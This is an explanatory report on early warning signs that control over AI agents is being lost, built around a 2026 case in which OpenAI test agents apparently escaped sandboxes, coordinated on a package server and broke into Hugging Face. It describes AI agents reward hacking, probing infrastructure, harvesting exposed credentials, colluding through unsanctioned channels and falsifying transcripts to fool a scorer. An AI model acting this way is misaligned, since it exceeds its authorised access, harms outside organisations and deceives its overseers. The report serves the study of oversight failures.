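# Early warning signals of loss of control over AI systems, and why developers missed them

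## Control, loss of control and what counts as a warning

Loss of control over an AI system means that the system acts outside its authorised limits and the people responsible for it cannot promptly correct or stop it. It ranges from brief lapses that do little damage to scenarios of human extinction. Systems often leave traces beforehand, such as probing their surroundings, using channels nobody gave them, or scoring well on a task by means nobody intended. An early warning signal is a trace that somebody could recognise in time. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, after more than two months of recorded signals. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of those signals could have triggered an earlier response. Whether anyone could have recognised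 them without hindsight is disputed, and the answer depends on how developers build and test these systems and on what "control" covers.

### Training, testing and internal use

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a task without a person directing each one. The model is a large language model, a trained network that can only take in text and return text. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that the rest of the agent is ordinary program code, called the harness. The harness passes the task to the model, carries out any tool call in the reply, such as running a command or opening a file, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Reviewers often read this text, called the chain of thought, to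 find out what an action was for.

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the coding tasks that Gui describes, the agent receives a past version of a software project and a description of a fault, and earns the reward if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. Developers can do this at scale because no human has to judge the work. The developer wants a correct repair, but the tests only approximate that goal, and training reinforces any behavior that passes them.

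Reward hacking is earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's technical report describes an example from the company's own training runs. An agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a weakness in the set-up, gained access to the hidden copy and submitted it as its answer. The answer matched, so the agent earned the reward and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. It also says the boundary between a hack and a legitimate solution is hard to draw during training, because finding a hidden shortcut is in many cases what one wants from an intelligent agent.

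Before release, developers also measure what a new model can do, including things they would not let a customer do with it, such as breaking into computers. They run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems and the internet. OpenAI turns off some of its usual safeguards during cybersecurity tests to measure the upper limit of the model's ability, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them. A sandbox can still allow some outside access. OpenAI's sandboxes had controlled openings for the software packages agents need and the web pages some tasks require.

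Employees may use a model before its public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that develops it, and adds that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they design to comply with any request. Frontier companies deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Some internal models are never released to the public, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. The earliest signals from a new model therefore tend to appear where only the developer's staff can see them.

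OpenAI chose to publish one such episode. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up in the same situation. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal access, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says it added the monitor because each step can look acceptable on its own even when the whole sequence produces a result nobody would approve.

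### Control as a feedback loop

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries before AI agents existed. STPA is the hazard analysis method based on it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies both to AI. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within stated bounds, called safety constraints, and an accident means that the system's controls did not keep it within them.

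A feedback loop should keep it there. A controller, for instance the staff who run an agent, takes control actions such as changing the agent's instructions, tightening a filter or shutting it down. These act on the controlled process, here the system that contains the agent. Sensors such as logs and automated monitors provide feedback. The controller then chooses the next action using a process model, which is its set of beliefs about how the process works and how it will respond. A human controller's process model is that person's understanding of the agent, whether or not it is correct.

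Control fails when the action, the feedback or the controller's model of the system is wrong. STPA sorts unsafe actions into four kinds: the controller fails to act when necessary, acts unnecessarily and creates a hazard, acts at the wrong time, or acts for too long or too short a time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble with AI, because agents can work much faster than the people in charge of them. People may also see that they ought to shut a system down but hold back because the company depends on the revenue it brings in or because they have staked their reputations on it.

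Feedback can be missing, false or late, and Barrett and colleagues also allow for an AI system manipulating it. Two measures describe the quality of feedback. Monitoring coverage is the share of a developer's AI activity that any monitor examines, and detection lag is the time between an event and the developer recognising what happened. Even when a monitor records an event within a second, the lag can run to weeks if nobody understands the record.

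A wrong process model is harder to notice, since everything else may appear to work. In reward hacking, for example, the controller may believe that training optimised the model for X when it actually rewarded something similar, X′, and no test distinguishes the two. The controller may also underestimate what the agent can do, so that the safeguards suit a weaker system. Even complete logs are of limited help to a controller who misunderstands the agent that produced them.

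Controllability is the degree to which the people responsible for a system can see what it does, correct it and stop it. It can decline for a long time before anything goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's observation that control systems often degrade because organisations grow complacent when no failure occurs, or because people's understanding of the process goes out of date. In a related process, the normalisation of deviance, an organisation comes to treat repeated departures from its own rules as acceptable. Audits and reviews of changes can detect this kind of decline. Barrett and colleagues count the absence of such audits as a weak signal too, so some warnings lie in the organisation and would never appear in a log of the agent's actions.

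Barrett and colleagues analyze only one simple loop in detail, in which humans control a system already in operation. The analysis leaves out training, the layers of management above the controller, and interactions among several agents, and its worked example is hypothetical. These are large omissions for a study of missed warnings, because an alert usually has to pass through management before work stops. The loop is useful for sorting failures, but Barrett and colleagues do not test whether it predicts them.

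### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how much has to go wrong. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, observe that an agent that cheats on a test arguably already meets the EU definition, while it seems implausible that any system now on the market meets the Safety Report's.

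To find out what people mean by "loss of control", Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from this derived three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Harm | Containment | Boundary |
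|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Easy, at little or no cost | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | Impossible | Existential catastrophe |

The dollar figure comes from a 2011 United States government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. Their examples of deviation are a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest one.

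Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, mainly because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the threshold (eight were bounded, four were extinction). This is fairly weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about losing control of AI mostly write about disasters, and that may be the only reason small cases are missing. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that has done little damage so far but that nobody can stop, which might be what an early warning looks like. They acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact, that cost is an imperfect proxy, and that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for the worse degrees.

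*The Missing Boundary* (2026) instead defines loss of control by an action's effect, however small. Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent executes, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ is the set of actions its operator has authorised in that state. The operator has lost control if, at some $t$, the action lies outside the authorised set ($a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$), it changes something externally observable ($\Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$), and no prevention mechanism interrupts the change. Unsafe intentions and attempts that the system safely blocks do not count.

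These tests give different results for the GitHub posting. It was unauthorised, visible from outside and uninterrupted, so it passes the test in *The Missing Boundary*. It is a deviation by Stix and colleagues' measure. It is a borderline case under the definition that opened this section, because OpenAI closed the posting quickly but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and later used it.

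A graded definition works best for studying warnings. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as something that varies in severity and in how fast it develops. It treats loss of control as a property of the whole system in which a model operates, so the same model may be under control in one company and out of control in another. A threshold of $1.4 billion would exclude nearly every event that could serve as a warning. The effect-based test would exclude every blocked attempt, though blocked attempts may be the best warnings available.

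### Precursors, near misses and false alarms

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that people look for warnings because loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when it may be too late to intervene. A precursor is an observable event or trend that makes a later loss of control more likely. Huang and colleagues list candidates from earlier research, including deceiving overseers, trying to get round oversight, and deliberately underperforming on tests to hide an ability.

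A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A false alarm is an alert raised by activity that turns out to be harmless. The monitor OpenAI built after the GitHub episode lets a user resume a session if it "has been falsely triggered". A monitor's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct, which can be low when harmful activity is rare.

Control, loss of control and warnings of it are easy to tell apart in theory. In an invented case, a monitor raises an alert on one log entry, which shows that an agent in a test run connected to the payroll server at 02:14 and that the connection closed after four seconds. The agent's task does not mention the server.

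The alert is a false alarm if an engineer had moved the test's data to that server without updating the task description, and the agent simply fetched the file it was supposed to fetch. It is a near miss if the agent had come across an administrator's password and sent a command to wipe the payroll records, which failed only because a nightly backup had locked them. Or the agent may have been stuck, tried every machine it could reach, found nothing useful on this one and moved on. It had no means of doing serious harm that night, but if agents in the same training programme do this more often every week, the connection is a precursor.

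The log entry is identical in each case. The differences show up in the engineer's record of changes, the server's own log, the agent's chain of thought and the pattern across other runs, but whoever is on duty at 02:14 may not have access to any of these. The categories also overlap, because a near miss is also a precursor if the same thing is likely to happen again with the records unlocked. And "makes a later loss of control more likely" is a prediction, which one log entry is not enough to confirm or rule out.

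### The six steps of a warning

Between an agent's odd behaviour and anyone outside the company hearing of it, a warning has to pass six steps.

1. Behaviour. The system does something unusual before the serious event. If it does not, there is no warning to find.
2. Trace. A record of the behaviour survives, such as a log entry or a chain of thought.
3. Detection. A monitor or a person picks that record out from all the others.
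4. Triage, the first judgement on an alert: what it is, how serious it is and who must know. The payroll entry would stand or fall here.
5. Decision. Somebody with authority stops the work, restricts it or lets it continue. This goes better with two sets of rules already in place. An escalation threshold is the stated condition at which an alert must go to people with more authority, or at which work must stop. Decision rights lay down who may pause, stop or restart a given activity.
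6. Outside report. The developer tells the people beyond its walls who need to know, for example a company whose systems the agent has reached, or a regulator.

If any one of these six steps fails, someone who needed the warning will miss it. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53 warnings in 100 would get through all six ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). In practice, the steps are not independent, since a responder who misjudges an alert at triage also keeps it from the people who could have decided to stop.

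## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, signal by signal

The fullest source on the intrusion is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. It dates many of the agents' actions to the minute but has only a few sentences on what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out the same day and differs from the technical report in a few places. The only independent inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers only 26 June to 13 July. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, carried it out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

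### The package server and the test

Almost every signal in this case involves Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that stores software packages. OpenAI's own copy gave the sandboxes a controlled way to get packages. Some sandboxes also had a filtered web connection, while others had no web connection. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download packages. Many agents logged in to it with a shared credential, and according to METR, Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore see traces of each other there.

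The July intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a target program with a specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way would count as a failure, but OpenAI's version of the scoring program only checked whether the flag was correct.

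Many of the tasks may have no solution. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that in 30 to 40% of them the target can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the intrusion, so unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of what followed.

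OpenAI ran ExploitGym without several protections that its customers' versions have. It switched off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking activity. Three other protections were also missing:

- the instructions in OpenAI's products that encourage a model to stay within bounds (these agents had lighter, generic ones);
- "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run;
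- the monitors that read agents' chains of thought, which OpenAI used on many training runs and on most internal coding work but not on these evaluations.

OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than any customer gets. After the incident, it repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and harness, and the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary. Of the missing protections, classifiers would have spoiled the measurement, but the experiments suggest that an instruction to leave outside systems alone might not have.

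### The sequence of events

The table counts days to 11 July, when agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. Its entries come from OpenAI's two accounts, except for the count of the agents, which comes from METR.

| Date (2026) | Days before 11 July | Event | Who saw it, and what they decided | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 82 | An agent writes a file to the package server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | This was the first known file of its kind |
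| 12 May | 60 | An agent leaves a message there for other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Such notes grew into a message board |
| About 26 May | 46 | Agents reach the internet through the server | An internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed access; OpenAI reports no decision | Other agents were using exposed Hugging Face logins on the same day |
| 27 June | 14 | A monitoring tool raises an alert for a port sweep | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop | Agents had gained administrator rights on 26 June |
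| 4–5 July | 7–6 | The server fails, and an administrator-level compromise comes to light | Incident responders took the server offline | The leaders in charge did not know about the message board |
| 5–7 July | 6–4 | OpenAI repairs the server | It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July | Agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | 0 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as it reports | About 700 agents took part |
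| 16 July | 5 days after | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI learned of it and made contact the next day | The intruders were OpenAI's agents |
| 17 July | 6 days after | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data | OpenAI reports no wider enquiry | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own network that week |
| 19 July | 8 days after | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity at OpenAI | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs | Agents had reached deep into a research cluster |
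| 20 July | 9 days after | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | It told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym altogether | Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen logins |

### April and May

The 20 April file appears only in the list of events at the end of OpenAI's report, whose narrative starts on 8 May. OpenAI does not say what the file contained or what the agent was working on. A new file on a server built to store files is a very weak signal, so the 82 days in the table should not count as usable warning time. The file does show that agents could write to a server they were only supposed to download from.

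On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent searched at length for a way round the block, then tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The attempt failed and left a stray file on the server.

The first message followed on 12 May, when an agent in another training run needed a protein database that its sandbox could not reach. It left a note asking any other agent that found the database to upload it. The agent's chain of thought shows that it did not expect this to work. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The login OpenAI had given them allowed them to write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

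OpenAI's report also describes an agent in the same experiment searching Hugging Face for the missing file on 13 May, using a Hugging Face user's login token that somebody had already exposed publicly. In September, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported findings by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher. He found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map the network for ways in, though they found no evidence of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. If his reading is right, agents were testing Hugging Face's defences 59 days before they got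 through them.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach any site on the internet through Artifactory, partly with the help of information from the message board. On the same day, agents with a filtered web connection found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository and set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service that let them reach other sites. This happened during unrelated research, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion.

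Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also found internet access that the rules did not allow, according to a single sentence in the technical report. This is the earliest sighting by a person in either of OpenAI's accounts, and it covers both of the behaviours that mattered in July. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew about the internet access as early as late May. "One team knew" would be more exact, because OpenAI does not report that the team told anyone else.

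Whatever the team did, the route stayed open. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents used Artifactory to contact an outside relay service on 4 June and the server's own internal interface on 12 June. On 17 June, agents on a second Artifactory server exchanged messages in both directions for the first time.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June (all times are in UTC), agents began using the message board to share a method for reaching other systems through the Artifactory server. That evening, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the server and created two administrator accounts of their own.

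On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research network. A port sweep tries many network entry points to see which ones respond, and intruders often run one before an attack. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was, in OpenAI's words, "using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a network pivot". A pivot is a machine that an intruder uses to reach others. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

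This time the alert reached people who could investigate it, and they diagnosed much of the problem. They found the right evaluation, the right server and two of the ways agents were misusing that server. They apparently did not find the administrator accounts, since OpenAI's report dates that discovery to 5 July. A port sweep may also look less alarming when it comes from agents whose assigned task is hacking. The run continued, and agents first ran their own code on the server on 29 June and kept control of it until 4 July.

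The 27 June alert is easy to overlook in OpenAI's accounts. The technical report mentions it in the narrative but not in the list of key events at the end, and the 16-entry timeline in OpenAI's shorter account has no entry between the administrator rights of 26 June and the outage of 4 July. Yet this is the only time before July when OpenAI describes staff considering whether to stop the agents and deciding against it.

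Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The record contains both kinds of failure. Nobody appears to have seen the file of 20 April or the message of 12 May when they were written. People did see the activity of late May and 27 June, but it continued.

### Outage, repair and restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and the server went down, and an alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised user account, repositories that should not have existed, altered settings, and add-ons that could run commands. Together these showed that an intruder had administrator-level control. The discovery owed a good deal to luck, since agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

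OpenAI opened a security incident, took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July. The security team removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Agents tried three times on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new server and failed each time. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

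OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. According to both of its accounts, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But a team had noticed message-board activity in late May, and on-call staff had identified the board only seven days before the outage.

The repair closed the known flaw behind the server break-in, but it did not address agents that routinely looked for ways to communicate and get online. The model behind most of the later activity had been in training while both routes were open. METR reports that OpenAI's researchers then launched several large ExploitGym experiments, with at least tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, many for days. In METR's data, the first runs begin at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt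 server came online, agents had reached a public bug-tracking site. That afternoon they had a new message board, this time made of folder names.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of the inner layer of their sandbox, and one got past OpenAI's network controls to the internet. Other agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running there for a similar hacking test, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them on the message board.

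Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose its credentials. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's report, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. In total, agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

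Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had slowed by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process ended the runs. OpenAI does not mention a decision to stop them in either of its accounts. It also reports no alert of its own about this activity between the restart and 19 July.

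### Disclosure and the link to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had got into its production systems. To analyse the attack, the company had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech news report. It first tried commercial AI models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an openly available Chinese model on its own machines.

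OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer that wanted to know whether the incident had affected its own data. In the previous two weeks, OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise during a hacking evaluation and had then resumed such evaluations. Its accounts do not suggest that anyone connected the two incidents on 17 July or looked for a connection.

The alert that led to the discovery concerned a different attack and contained nothing that pointed to Hugging Face. After 13 July, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research network, and at 12:03 on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained full control of a machine, obtained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including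 credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Some of these agents belonged to another internal model and had picked up signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. The responders' discovery on 20 July came nine days after the intrusion began and 55 days after the internal team's observation in late May, counting from 26 May.

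### How many agents took part, and why

METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

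One agent, stuck on a task it had correctly judged impossible, posted a request for help on the board at about 23:00 on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them took part in it, though some only briefly. Many recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI, in its shorter account, also reported that some agents refused to take part and that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

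These counts do not conflict with OpenAI's technical report, which counts compromised machines and repositories rather than agents. OpenAI's report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a similar motive, saying Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test.

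METR found that the agents mostly did not need answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next days looking for a way to fool that check, and METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One leading agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

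OpenAI gives both explanations in its shorter account. It names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer. METR's explanation fits the dates better, since the flags were available two days before the attack. However, the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

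If a reviewer looking for early signs expects agents to steal answers, they may relax once the agents have them. These agents went on to a much larger attack after they had the correct flags.

The accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the cases it saw were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, and neither organisation says whether they are.

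### What the public record leaves out

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is about late May, when a team noticed the message board and the internet access. OpenAI has not said which team it was, how much it saw, whether it reported this, or whether anyone considered stopping the training run. OpenAI says a little more about 27 June, but not what the on-call staff knew about the server's condition or whether anyone senior heard of the alert. It also does not say who approved the 7 July restart, or what evidence they had that it was safe.

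No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of April, May or any decision by its staff, so the public has to rely on it. METR's inquiry covered events only from 26 June, nearly all of its material dates from 7 July or later, and it did not examine OpenAI's own response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The complaint is fair, because the report gives their conclusions, such as the advice of 27 June, without the arguments behind them.

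OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have". Neither identifies the signals. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

Later reports have added other events to the record besides the probing of Hugging Face in May. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring of tests. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's models entered several Australian government websites without permission during training in June, for which the company apologised on 28 September. The August report mentions neither the employees' warnings nor the Australian incidents. California has since sued OpenAI. According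 to SGGP, the complaint alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 of them public.

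## How behaviour changes before control is lost

In May, OpenAI's agents had already done most of what they would do in July, but on a smaller scale. They had left notes for one another on the package server, used other people's logins and found a way to get online. Agents built on another developer's models have done similar things in tests outside OpenAI. Five kinds of behaviour recur often enough to treat as precursors: reward hacking, probing of infrastructure, use of unsanctioned channels, gathering of credentials or privileges, and concealment. Researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

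### Five recurring precursors

Reward hacking is the best-measured warning sign in AI behaviour, and most cases are mundane. OpenAI found that the vast majority of cheating in its training runs consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it tried on its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes attempted to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action that serves the task's goal as cheating, so its figure also includes some of the other precursors. METR found that the agent had cheated in 16% of the runs that appeared to have succeeded on very long tasks, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow.

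Probing means testing the surrounding machines and services for openings when the task does not call for it. OpenAI found it particularly common when the tools or internet access an agent expected were missing or faulty. It is hard to estimate how many agents probe. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so at most about 6% reached the board, but others probably probed and found nothing.

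Agents can create unsanctioned communication channels by accident. In OpenAI's training runs, agents wrote notes into shared systems as a kind of memory, or just to see whether the system would accept them. Other agents found the notes, inferred that someone else was there, and sometimes began to use the same place to collaborate. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the models carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off. It describes such cases as rare in training.

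Searching for credentials is a precursor to loss of control because credentials and privileges change what an agent can do next. With a login that somebody has left exposed online, an agent can make requests that would otherwise be blocked, and those requests look like an ordinary user's. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's system card describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew 34 serious flags (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73 (about 13 per 10,000), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Although Astra drew less than half as many serious flags in total, flags for searching for credentials were more frequent with Astra than with Sol.

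An agent has a reason to hide what it did once it has taken a forbidden route and expects to be checked. In July, agents called another agent "poisoned" if the correct flag had already appeared in its transcript through a forbidden route, because they assumed the scorer would search for the flag's first appearance. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. All the agents in that data had used the message board, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that never found it. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, even though they often described the plan openly there.

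### How training can strengthen the habit

In one example from OpenAI's review of its training runs, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with an "updated" time at a particular moment in April 2025. The site had no way to set this time, so the task was broken. The agent searched its environment and discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It received the reward, and training could then reinforce every step that led to it, including the search.

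A simplified model of reinforcement learning shows why broken tasks matter so much. Suppose an agent goes out of bounds with probability $q$. Out of bounds it succeeds with probability $w$, and within bounds with probability $s$. Its expected reward is

$$R = qw + (1-q)s$$

and the simplest training methods change its tendency to go out of bounds in proportion to

$$q(1-q)(w-s).$$

On a sound task, $s$ is usually larger than $w$, so the last bracket is negative and training discourages the detour. On a broken task, $s$ is zero, so training encourages the detour as long as it sometimes works. If the environment blocks the detour every time, $w$ is also zero and the agent learns nothing.

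Real training is much messier than this model, but the model suggests how the habit might generalise. An agent that trains on both kinds of task can learn to stay within bounds while the tools work and to look for a way round when they fail. It would then behave well in any test where everything works. OpenAI's observation that probing clustered around missing and faulty tools fits this explanation. So does July's ExploitGym run, in which many agents had tasks they could not complete as intended.

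OpenAI says that it tries to repair the broken tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training runs make it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

OpenAI shows that training rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour and that the behaviour became more frequent, but not that the rewards caused the increase. Models also become more capable during training, and a more capable agent may find more opportunities to go out of bounds without being more inclined to look for them. One way to separate the two explanations would be to remove the tasks suspected of rewarding the behaviour, train again and compare the results. OpenAI's technical report does not describe such an experiment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR considers such experiments helpful and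 wants outside researchers to be able to search the training data for similar incidents.

### Why a count of events can miss the change

After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had also increased in one of the runs behind the internal research model.

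The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted these cases on an expanded scale, which suggests they remained a small part of the total.

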